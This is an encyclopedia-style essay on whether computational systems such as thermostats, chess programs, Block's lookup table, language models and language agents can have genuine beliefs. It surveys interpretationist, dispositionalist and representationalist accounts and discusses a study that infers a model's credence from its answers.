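# Whether artificial computational systems can have genuine beliefs

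## What belief is, and which machines are in question

Whether artificial computational systems can have genuine beliefs is a question in the philosophy of mind. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that a system that works by computation, such as a computer program, could believe something in the full sense that a person does. Others think it could only behave as if it did. People already talk loosely about machines as if they had beliefs, for example when they say that a phone "thinks" its owner is still in Paris. Researchers also talk this way. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) treats what chatbots "believe" about reality and about what matters as something that may shape what they say and do. How much of this talk is literally true depends partly on the machines and partly on what belief is.

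Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than everyday English does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case or regarding it as true. The word does not imply doubt, faith or reflection. A person can believe that she has a head, or that there is a mug on the desk, without ever having put either thought into words.

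The object of a belief is a proposition, something that can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are two sentences that express the same proposition. Belief is one of several propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition. For example, Ahmed may hope that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while his sister doubts it and his neighbour believes it. These three attitudes have the same content, which is what a state represents as being so.

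### Belief and its near relations

Several things lie close enough to belief that a machine might have one of them and pass for a believer.

Knowledge is the state closest to belief. Someone who thinks that whales are fish believes it but does not know it, because it is false. Most philosophers treat knowledge as justified true belief that meets some further condition, which they have argued over since the 1960s. So a chatbot's false answer counts against its knowledge but does not by itself count against its having beliefs, since people often believe false things.

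Credence is degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. If a woman thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, her credence that it is open is 0.75, and on the standard account she should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is open. Belief seems to be more than high credence. A person with one ticket in a huge fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still regard the matter as open, yet believe outright that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower.

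Belief and assertion can occur without each other. A Muscovite in 1937 might think Stalin's purges wrong and keep quiet about it. An actor who announces that the castle is under siege sounds as if he is asserting it, but he doesn't believe it. This distinction matters for language models because they produce almost nothing but text.

Acceptance means treating something as settled for a purpose. A student who wants to prove that the square root of 2 is not a fraction begins by supposing that it is one and reasons from there. She accepts the supposition for the sake of argument without believing it. People can also believe something without accepting it. A careful climber may be sure that a ladder is sound and still not rely on it until he has checked.

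Belief also differs from mere stored information. A book on molluscs contains the sentence "garden snails are hermaphrodites" but doesn't believe it. Kai reads the book, remembers the fact days later during a film about snails, and tells his daughter. Kai's brain and the book both hold the information, but only Kai can use it to draw conclusions and decide what to do. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) suggested that a trip-planning program might treat books as having "a passive form of knowledge", which is a fair description. A large part of the dispute is about whether a machine's memory is more like Kai's or the book's.

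Beliefs also differ in whether they are active at the moment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. Her belief is occurrent when it is at the front of her mind, as it may be while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, and dispositional, or standing, while she fills in a tax form. At any given time, nearly all of a person's beliefs are dispositional, and people keep their beliefs even in dreamless sleep. So being idle does not by itself show that a program has no beliefs.

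Belief differs from desire in what philosophers call direction of fit. Suppose one man believes there is milk in the fridge, another wants there to be, and the fridge is empty. The first man is mistaken and ought to change his mind, while the second has made no mistake and has reason to put milk in the fridge. Even a thermostat has a rough counterpart of each state, since its reading is supposed to match the room's temperature and the heating is supposed to make the room match the setting.

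All these states have intentionality, the property of being about something. A note on a shop door that reads "back at five" is about the shopkeeper's return, but only because people wrote it and can read it, so its intentionality is called derived. A person's expectation that the shopkeeper will be back at five seems to be about her return whether or not anybody interprets it, and philosophers call that intentionality original. Many people suspect that computers have only derived intentionality. The best-known argument for that suspicion is John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man follows rules for manipulating symbols he doesn't understand.

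### Functionalism and eliminativism

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what it does. Similarly, a device is a hard drive because of how it takes in data and gives them back, whether it is plastic or steel and whether it uses magnetic tape or lasers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some of the causal relations that functionalists take to be typical of belief. Looking at a red shirt in good light tends to cause the belief that it is red. Someone who believes P, and believes that P implies Q, tends to come to believe Q when she thinks about both. A person who wants something and believes that a certain act would bring it about tends to form the intention to act. And when conditions favour sincerity, a person who believes something tends to say so. On this view, anything in a state with that role has the belief, whatever the thing is made of. The idea that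 one kind of mental state could occur in very different materials is called multiple realisation, and the stock example is a Martian who can be in pain despite having nothing like human nerves. If functionalism is right, being made of silicon does not prevent a machine from having beliefs. It remains open whether any particular machine has a state with the right role, and how much of the role is enough. Many functionalists have endorsed the view without specifying which causal relations they mean.

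Eliminativists hold that nobody has beliefs, humans included. Paul Churchland defended this view in 1981 and Stephen Stich did so in a 1983 book, though Stich later softened his position. They argue that everyday talk of beliefs and desires amounts to a prescientific theory of behaviour. Once neuroscience has advanced far enough, it will replace that theory, and beliefs will be abandoned as phlogiston and the celestial spheres were. People may still say "she believes", much as they say that the sun goes down. If this is right, neither machines nor humans have beliefs. This differs from the common scepticism about AI. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes sceptics who think it a category error to ascribe beliefs to language models, and milder ones who think it a useful pretence. Most such sceptics assume that humans do have beliefs. An eliminativist can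 still ask whether machines have whatever humans have instead of beliefs.

### Two questions and five machines

Whether any computational system could have beliefs is a different question from whether any existing system has them, though people often treat the two questions as one. If no computational system could have beliefs, then none does, but if one could, it remains open whether anybody has built it. The questions also call for different evidence. An argument that computation as such leaves out something essential to belief needs no experiments on particular models, while a claim about a present system has to rest on how that system behaves or on what happens inside it.

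Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, address only existing systems. They tested whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers and treated as its credence, predicts its other answers. They concluded that "belief" is a useful description of highly capable models, but set aside whether being predictable in this way is what belief fundamentally is, so a reader could accept all their measurements and still deny that the models have beliefs.

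Five machines serve as test cases, because they separate features that humans have all at once.

- A thermostat. McCarthy picked it for its simplicity. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* describes one that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting and off when it is a degree above. McCarthy allows it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, that it is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about the weather, about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on. He admitted that the ascription was partly a provocation, and that nobody needs it to understand thermostats.
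- A chess program. An opponent can often foresee its moves by assuming that it wants to protect its queen and doesn't expect anyone to give up a rook for a pawn. Its behaviour is far richer than the thermostat's, but it is all about 64 squares.
- A giant lookup table. The philosopher Ned Block imagined it in 1981. Its database holds every possible exchange up to some length, each with a sensible reply. When someone types a message, the machine searches for the matching entry and returns the reply stored there. The table would be far too large to build. Its use is as a thought experiment: it converses as well as an intelligent person and does nothing inside except search.
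- A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.
- An agent, which is a language model inside software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work towards a goal over many steps. Told to rebook a cancelled flight, it might search for seats, record that the 9:40 is full, and try the next one. The recorded sentence then makes a difference to what the system does, where a bare language model would only have produced it as text.

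### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner describe the standard design, the transformer.

1. Software cuts the text so far into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector.
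2. The vectors pass through the layers. At each layer a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector with information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can in this way take up information from "class".
3. The network then computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next given all the tokens before it: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", the token "be" gets a high probability.
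4. The software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A whole answer comes out one token at a time.

The weights come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, engineers run the network over text and code, often trillions of words. At each position the network predicts the next token, and a formula called the loss scores the prediction. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions.

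In the second stage, post-training, engineers train the base model further on examples of prompts with good responses, and then on human rankings of its answers, so that it tends to give helpful, honest and harmless answers. The most advanced models also learn to write a "reasoning trace" before they answer. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* reports one account in which pretraining teaches the model a range of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

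The probabilities in step 3 are probabilities that a piece of text comes next, not credences. A model may give a high probability to the last word of a false sentence because people often write that sentence. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street raised this difficulty in 2025, and Millière and Buckner call the gap between the probability of a token and credence in a proposition a "bridging problem".

### The form of the arguments

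Nearly all arguments about belief in machines start from the premise that belief requires some condition C. The second premise is that a particular system meets C, fails to meet it, or could never meet it, and the corresponding conclusion is that the system believes, does not believe, or could never believe. The negative versions are valid as they stand. But a system might meet one requirement of belief and lack another, so anyone who argues that a machine does believe has to claim that C is sufficient as well as necessary.

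People disagree about what sort of thing a belief is. In *True Believers*, Dennett describes two camps. One holds that whether a person has a certain belief is an objective matter of what is inside him, like whether he has a certain virus. The other holds that it is more like whether he has style or talent. If the first camp is right, we would have to look inside a machine to find out whether it has beliefs.

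Donald Davidson's argument about language shows how a proposed condition C can go wrong. Davidson held that to have any beliefs a creature must have the concept of belief, which includes grasping that beliefs can be false, and that this takes language. The thermostat and the chess program clearly fail this condition. But many developmental psychologists think that children don't grasp that beliefs can be false until they are at least three. Davidson must then either reject that finding or say that two-year-olds believe nothing, and neither option is attractive. Any other C can be tested the same way, by applying it first to creatures whose beliefs are not seriously in doubt. A condition is probably too strong if toddlers fail it, and most people will think it too weak if a thermostat meets it, though John McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs to thermostats.

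Claims that a system fails C can also be mistaken. A sceptic may argue that language models lack beliefs because belief takes more than predicting text, and predicting text is all they do. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. Post-training optimises the model for things other than prediction, and in any case a system's training objective doesn't fully describe what the system does. I think Millière and Buckner are right, but their reply only removes a reason for denying that language models have beliefs, without giving a reason to think that they do.

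McCarthy would "not even try to meet objections" of the form "Unless it also does X", because he wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time and not as a bundle called mind. This is a good answer to someone who denies that a machine has beliefs because it has no sense of humour, but it doesn't answer someone who argues that X is part of what believing is.

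## Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system believes something if the best rational interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief. If they are right, an observer can find out what a machine believes from its behaviour alone, and it doesn't matter whether the system runs on neurons or silicon. Daniel Dennett's version is the best known.

### The intentional stance

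Dennett starts from three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance finds out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, and applies the laws of physics. A cook does this, roughly, when she foresees what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. Someone who takes the design stance skips the physics and assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, though the method fails if somebody fills the clock with liquid helium. The intentional stance has four steps:

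1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do what furthers those desires if those beliefs are true.

The rule for the second step is to credit the agent with all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available through its experience. The rule credits a guest at a party with the belief that the food is in the kitchen, but not with a belief about the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers, although she could easily have counted them. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may falsely believe that there is a snake on the barstool because he seems to see one and knows that he is sitting a yard away. Dennett thought the rule would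 cover at least nine-tenths of anyone's beliefs.

Dennett's thesis is that any system whose behaviour people can predict reliably and extensively in this way is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one. This seems to count far too many things as believers. For example, we could correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett answers that the stance adds no predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit.

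Robert Nozick raised a harder problem. Suppose Martians could predict every human movement from physics alone, as easily as an engineer predicts a thermostat. It would then seem that humans are believers only from the viewpoint of observers less clever than the Martians. Dennett replies that these Martians would be missing something real. They could calculate exactly how a stockbroker's finger will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they would miss that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with much the same effect on the market. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. The Earthling overhears Mrs Gardner on the phone and learns from her half of the conversation that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and a bottle of wine. He predicts that a car will pull up with two people and a bottle in it. The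 Martian can reach the same prediction only by tracking an enormous number of physical interactions along the route, so the Earthling's success looks like magic to him. On Dennett's view, people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works on a given system is an objective fact.

### When a pattern is real

The reply to Nozick needs an account of how a pattern can exist whether or not anybody notices it. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, borrowed one from the theory of data compression. A pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a point-by-point list, even if nobody ever finds that description. Geometry Matters illustrates this with six images of a checkerboard, each with more random noise than the one before. Every image takes up 65 KB uncompressed. After compression, the clean image takes up 1 KB, the next four take up 19, 30,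 46 and 58 KB, and the noisiest still takes up 65 KB. The last image has no pattern left for the compression program to exploit, and the four before it retain part of the pattern.

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict where the glider will be after 400 steps without calculating the state of any cell, if nothing gets in its way. Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort in people's behaviour. They let us describe that behaviour far more briefly than a record of people's movements would, though with some errors.

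There may therefore sometimes be no fact about exactly what a person believes. When people deceive themselves or hold contradictory opinions, two interpretations may fit their behaviour about equally well, and Dennett says nothing further settles which is right. Such cases are fairly rare in humans, so the account can tolerate them. But if a machine's answers changed with the wording of every question, its behaviour, like the noisier images, would have little or no pattern to find. The compression test doesn't establish whether a shorter description is also more likely to be true.

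### Lewis and Davidson on interpreting a stranger

Dennett tells an observer to assign a system the beliefs it "ought" to have. David Lewis and Donald Davidson each tried to state rules for assigning beliefs in the hardest case, where the interpreter starts with no knowledge of the subject's mind or language.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out from those facts what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. One of Lewis's principles, rationalisation, says that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. This is not enough by itself, because different beliefs and desires can explain the same action. If Karl takes a carton from the fridge, he may want milk and believe the carton contains milk, or he may want paint and believe it contains paint. Lewis therefore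 adds a principle of charity, which says that Karl should have the beliefs and desires that someone with his history of evidence and training ought to have. Karl has poured milk from such cartons all his life, so charity rules out the paint interpretation. Other principles tie his words to his beliefs.

Davidson's "Radical Interpretation" (1973) addresses the problem that whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends both on what it means and on what he believes. Suppose an interpreter notices that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him. The sentence could mean that it is raining, in which case Kurt is right, or that the sun is out, in which case he is wrong every time. The interpreter can get started only by assuming that Kurt is right about most things. Davidson considers this assumption more than a convenient guess, because he thinks an ideally informed interpreter would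 miss nothing about what a speaker believes.

Davidson's argument that belief takes language, the one that makes trouble for two-year-olds, comes from *Rational Animals* (1982) and goes roughly as follows.

1. A creature that has beliefs must be capable of surprise. If a man believes that he has a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty, he is surprised.
2. Surprise involves noticing that what one believed was false. This is a thought about a belief, so it requires the concept of belief.
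3. To have the concept of belief is to grasp that there is a difference between how someone takes things to be and how they are.
4. A creature can grasp that difference only by communicating with others in a language.
5. So only a creature with a language has beliefs.

Davidson admitted that he didn't know how to prove the fourth step. The second step looks even weaker. A dog that expects food in its bowl and finds none may stop, sniff around the bowl and go to look for its owner. To explain this, we need an expectation that there is food, a perception that there is none, and some process that replaces the first with the second. The dog doesn't also have to think about its expectation as an expectation. A belief can turn out false without the believer reflecting that it was false, and Davidson's argument works only if surprise involves that reflection.

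If the argument succeeded, it would exclude dogs and thermostats from having beliefs, but not obviously language models, which produce fluent language and can write sensibly about other people's mistakes. Davidson would have asked whether the models' words connect with objects they share with other speakers, which is a question about grounded meaning.

### Superficialism and two cautious substitutes

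Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, treats interpretationism as one kind of superficialism. Superficialism about belief is the view that what a thing believes depends entirely on facts near the surface, such as how it does and would behave. On this view, brain states and hidden architecture matter only because they produce the surface facts. The purely behavioural versions imply that a creature of solid balsa wood, though physically impossible, would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted like a person who believes it. Schwitzgebel's own version is a form of dispositionalism that counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of the surface.

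Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes him extraverted, but being extraverted is just a matter of tending to act, think and feel in certain ways. An alien with the same tendencies and a quite different brain would be just as extraverted. Schwitzgebel also asks why we care what people believe. We want to know what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees because it tells us what to buy for her birthday and what she may be thinking about someone who wears them. Suppose that her neighbour has all the same dispositions but a different internal design, and a philosopher insists that the neighbour only "schmelieves" that dungarees are hideous. We would soon want a word for what the friend and the neighbour share, and we would use it in nearly all the ways we now use "believe".

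This argument is persuasive about two people who share all their dispositions. But an observer sees only a small sample of what a machine would do, and its internal workings are evidence about the rest. Superficialists can accept this, because they deny only that internal workings are part of what belief is.

Schwitzgebel expects people to argue for a long time about whether machines are conscious, and to need a way to talk about what robots "know" in the meantime. He therefore defines belief*, which leaves consciousness out. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, often relies on it when it is relevant to something else, rarely says anything that conflicts with it, draws the obvious conclusions, and continues to do all this until it receives new evidence. In March 2025 he judged that chatbots met these conditions for common knowledge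 like this but mostly failed them elsewhere. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron and gave iron the wrong atomic number, then listed the elements correctly and ended with cobalt, the right answer.

The idea suits robots even better. If a nursing robot left the pills in the second drawer yesterday and somebody has since moved them, it will go to the second drawer, and it is natural to say that it thinks the pills are still there. Schwitzgebel suggests that people will find the asterisk awkward to say, and that the word "belief" may shift its meaning instead.

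In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers describes chatbots as having quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that P if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes P. An interpretationist would define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term. Saying that a travel assistant quasi-believes that the flight leaves from Terminal 2 explains why it sent the passenger there, but leaves open whether it has real beliefs. Chalmers thinks that current models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs, even if they are too erratic to have any on some subjects.

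Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. ELIZA was a 1960s program that turned people's statements back into questions, so "I'm worried about my mother" might get "Tell me more about your family". He thinks ELIZA differs in kind from a language model, and that we'll eventually have to decide which systems have real beliefs and desires. The ELIZA example isn't decisive, because attributing curiosity to ELIZA helps us predict very little that we couldn't predict better from its short script. Congdon is right that we'll have to decide, but Chalmers's term was never meant to settle that question. The risk is that people start using "quasi-belief" to leave the question open and end up using it to mean "not really a belief", which would need an argument.

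### The argument that language agents believe

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing AI systems have beliefs according to most leading theories of belief. They apply interpretationism and what they call narrow dispositionalism, which leaves out conscious experience. Their argument from these two views has three premises.

1. According to narrow dispositionalism, a system believes P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires if P and its other beliefs were true, and it desires P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if its beliefs were true. According to interpretationism, it has these beliefs and desires if they make rational sense of its behaviour.
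2. Neither view requires any particular internal structure, biological or otherwise.
3. Language agents have the dispositions in question, and their behaviour makes rational sense in this way.
4. So if either view is correct, language agents have beliefs and desires.

The evidence for the third premise comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant, or agent, is a program built around a language model. The program records the agent's observations in English, then uses the model to pick out the memories that matter, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day, which the agent can revise. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent went round the town inviting people, asked them what they wanted to do there, and worked their suggestions into the plans. Goldstein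 and Kirk-Giannini point out that it is very hard to say what unifies these conversations without mentioning the party.

They also consider the kind of functionalism Lewis defended in 1972. Lewis collects the platitudes of everyday psychology about what beliefs and desires do, replaces the mental words with blanks, and looks for whatever states fill the blanks. Programmers built language agents to work more or less according to these platitudes, so the sentences in the agents' files are obvious candidates.

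The first two premises summarise the two views fairly, so the argument depends mainly on the third. A single party is weak evidence for it. An agent with a real belief about the date should act on it consistently across situations, for instance by correcting a guest who turns up a day early or by buying the food in time, and the example doesn't establish how often the Smallville agents would do so. They ran on GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models, so a better test using a current model might well support the argument. However, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on some dispositionalist theories a simple program that learns by reward would also have beliefs if it responded to changes around it in ways that served its goals. A reader who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt those theories.

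### A test with one hidden number

Smolin and Wilder (September 2026) tested talk of belief numerically by inferring a model's credence from some of its answers and using that credence to predict the others.

They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. Each medical case was the profile of a real patient from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. Each case in the second domain was a transcript of the party game Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. Each case in the third domain described a social science experiment, and the unknown was which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

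Each model answered 16 prompts about each case. One asked for a probability, two asked for a choice among five levels or ranges of likelihood, and 13 asked for a decision between two options. Twelve of the decisions formed four sets of three, and the decisions in each set had the same probability threshold. In one set, the first decision was whether to screen a patient, following a rule to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 20%. The second was whether to take a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. The third was whether to screen if missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy person. Anyone who cares only about the expected result should say yes to all three if their credence is above 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2, and no to all three if it is below. The other sets had thresholds of 33.3%, 10% and 5%.

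The statistical model gives each case one hidden number z between 0 and 1. For each decision j, it relates z to the probability that the language model says yes:

logit Pr(yes to j) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Here logit(z) means ln(z/(1 − z)), which maps numbers between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. The ratio of α to β sets the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely, and β sets how sharply the answers change around it. For example, with the invented values α = 2.77 and β = 2, yes and no are equally likely at z = 0.2. The model would recommend screening about 75% of the time when z is 0.3 and about 16% when z is 0.1. The probability that the language model states is treated as a noisy reading whose average is z.

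These restrictions matter because if the curves could take any shape, one real number could encode any behaviour, and a good fit would mean nothing. Because β is positive, a higher z always makes a yes more likely, as a higher credence should. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves and a second hidden number, but neither gave a detectable improvement.

They fitted the curves on some of the cases. On the rest, they inferred z from a model's three probability reports and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the reports. For highly capable models, the concordance index was between 0.8 and 0.95. This index is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. The predictions accounted for 60 to 90% of the variance in the responses. Less capable models scored much lower, and the relation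 between z and their decisions was in the right direction but weak and noisy.

The transfer tests are more impressive because the observer had never seen the type of question. Smolin and Wilder fitted one shared curve on two of the three framings (threshold, bet and relative cost) and used it to predict decisions in the third. They did the same across three domains, and then tested the curve with both framing and domain changed. For the best models, ranking accuracy stayed close to 1 and the curve explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variance. Accuracy dropped considerably for the weaker models.

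For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that all the other responses gave together. The strongest models also switched from no to yes close to the threshold in the instructions, whereas weaker ones often required a higher probability when the same decision was framed as a bet. If z is the model's whole opinion of a case, its decision should add no information about the truth once z is known. In capable models, the decision added little, under 5% in relative terms.

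In a separate experiment, the researchers had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per domain. They sampled five probabilities from each piece of reasoning, which made 750 answers per model in each domain. Answers to a case were more alike when they followed the same reasoning, which typically explained about half of the variation within the case. A second round used 20 pieces of reasoning per case and all 16 prompts. Responses that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict those that followed another, but usually less well than responses that followed the same reasoning. So something like an opinion forms while the model reasons, which bears on whether the believer would be the model or a single conversation.

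Smolin and Wilder claim only that "belief" is useful in settings like these. They take no side on whether interpretationism is true or whether belief needs a particular kind of internal state, and they warn against assuming that the models form or revise beliefs by the mechanisms that humans use. Because their tests cover only one-off decisions about a yes-or-no question, the tests don't directly support the claim about language agents.

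The results undercut one common reason for scepticism, that models give whatever answer the wording suggests, with nothing stable behind it. That was a reasonable view of many earlier models and is still partly true of weak ones. But passing the test can't be sufficient for belief. A small program that calculated each patient's risk from a formula, printed it, and compared it with the threshold in the prompt would pass almost perfectly, and few people would say it believed anything about the patient.

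### Thermostats again

The little program resembles a thermostat, and the usual objection to interpretationism is that it counts such things as believers. DeVita objects more generally, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, that the view ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints the passage in which John Searle calls John McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs his all-time favourite exaggeration on behalf of computers. Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listed three.

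McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* argues that describing a machine in mental terms is sometimes the only way to express what we know about its state. Even with a program's full text, we may be unable to observe its current state, and a simulation of it might be a billion times too slow to be useful. Neither difficulty applies to a thermostat, whose state anyone can see and whose workings can be described in a sentence.

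Dennett accepts the thermostat as a limiting case and asks what its belief could be about. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler. If an engineer connected the same device to different parts, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So we can say at most that it "believes" that some A is too F. But the engineer could give it an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear for complaints, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without being rebuilt, until it becomes hard to imagine any that would suit it except keeping this house warm. Dennett says that the device then has beliefs about heat and about this room, though he thinks no single point in the process marks the change.

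This is a good account of how a state might come to have a definite content, but it is little help to someone who thinks the plain thermostat has no beliefs at all. To rule out such beliefs, an interpretationist needs an extra condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use William Child's distinction between pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is enough to be one, and supplemented interpretationism, on which it is enough only if certain background conditions hold. They read Dennett as a supplemented interpretationist who requires that ascribing beliefs explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does.

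The condition excludes the thermostat, because "heat on below 19 degrees, off above 21" predicts everything it does, and talk of belief only makes the description longer. It also excludes the kidney program, whose formula is short and exact. The compression test from *Real Patterns* would not have excluded either by itself, because even a story about what the thermostat believes is much shorter than a list of every time it switched the boiler on last winter. Excluding them requires a comparison with rival explanations. For a large language model, that comparison favours belief, at least for now. Nobody has a short formula for its answers, while in Smolin and Wilder's data one number summarises sixteen responses fairly well.

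But if researchers found a short and exact account of how a language model produces its answers, this condition would imply that the model had never had beliefs, even though its behaviour was no different. Dennett could reply that two patterns can both be real in the same system, and that discovering one doesn't abolish the other. But the same reasoning would make the thermostat a believer again. It seems better to accept a scale of belief with thermostats at the very bottom, as Dennett mostly does, than to make what a thing believes depend on how simply it can be explained.

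### A machine that only looks things up

Ned Block's lookup table is a more serious problem because it converses as well as a person. Block described it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) as a counterexample to the idea that intelligence is a capacity to respond sensibly, and it works equally well against behavioural accounts of belief. Suppose its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. If someone asks where it would go on holiday, it gives a sensible answer and sticks to it for the rest of the hour. The intentional stance predicts its replies very well, and the table meets Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* as far as an hour's conversation can test them. Yet Block thought it had no intelligence of its own and displayed only that of its programmers.

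The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself made a rough estimate that if there are 10¹⁵ sensible sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table that used one atom per conversation would run out at the sixth sentence. Claude Shannon's estimate that English text carries about one bit of information per letter gives a larger figure. An hour of typing at 40 words a minute comes to some 14,400 characters, which would make 2¹⁴⁴⁰⁰ conversations, or about 10⁴³³⁵. The machine needs only one reply to each thing the human says, so we can halve both exponents, but the table would still be far too large to build.

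A real chatbot therefore can't be Block's machine. A language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. It may have memorised many short passages, but it can't have stored an answer to every conversation, so it must produce most of its replies by some method that needs less storage. Stuart Shieber argued in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that passing a conversation test becomes good evidence of intelligence again if we add a limit on the machine's storage.

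But Block was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a physically impossible example can refute such a claim. If believing were just behaving in a certain way, the table would have beliefs in any universe large enough to hold it. An interpretationist can accept that result, as a strict superficialist should, or make the limit on size part of the account of belief. Dennett's remarks on combinatorial explosion point towards the second option. He notes that a small increase in what a system can do tends to multiply its internal complexity, and that the brain, being finite and compact, must have some economical and extendable way of representing things.

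But it is hard to see why a machine should lose its beliefs merely because it has too much memory. A limit on size presumably matters because it forces a machine to reuse what it stores. A small machine can't hold a separate entry for every occasion on which it might need the fact that the pills are in the second drawer, so it has to store the fact once, or a few times, and use it whenever it is relevant. The table never does this. Its replies about the pills agree only because its programmers made them agree, and if someone changed one entry, the others would stay as they were. An interpretationist who excludes the table for this reason has added a requirement about how the machine works inside.

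## Belief as an internal representation

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the causal role of a belief. Jerry Fodor defended the best-known version of this view in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987).

### Fodor's account

On Fodor's account, someone believes that P if and only if she has an inner representation M that means that P and has the causal role of a belief in her. M, which philosophers call the vehicle, is a physical state, such as a pattern of activity in a brain or the contents of a computer's memory. A nurse who believes that the pills are in the second drawer has a state with that meaning, and it makes her reach for that drawer when she wants the pills. If a state with the same meaning instead made her put the pills there, it would be a desire.

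Fodor thought that mental representations have parts, as sentences do. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which is easy to explain if both thoughts use the same parts in a different order. Structure also helps to explain reasoning. Suppose the nurse believes that the pills are in the second drawer or the third, and then finds the third one empty. A mechanism that responds only to the form of her representations can derive "A" from "A or B" and "not B". Computers routinely do this, and Fodor took the computer as his model of thinking. His account therefore allows machines to have beliefs, as long as their states can have content.

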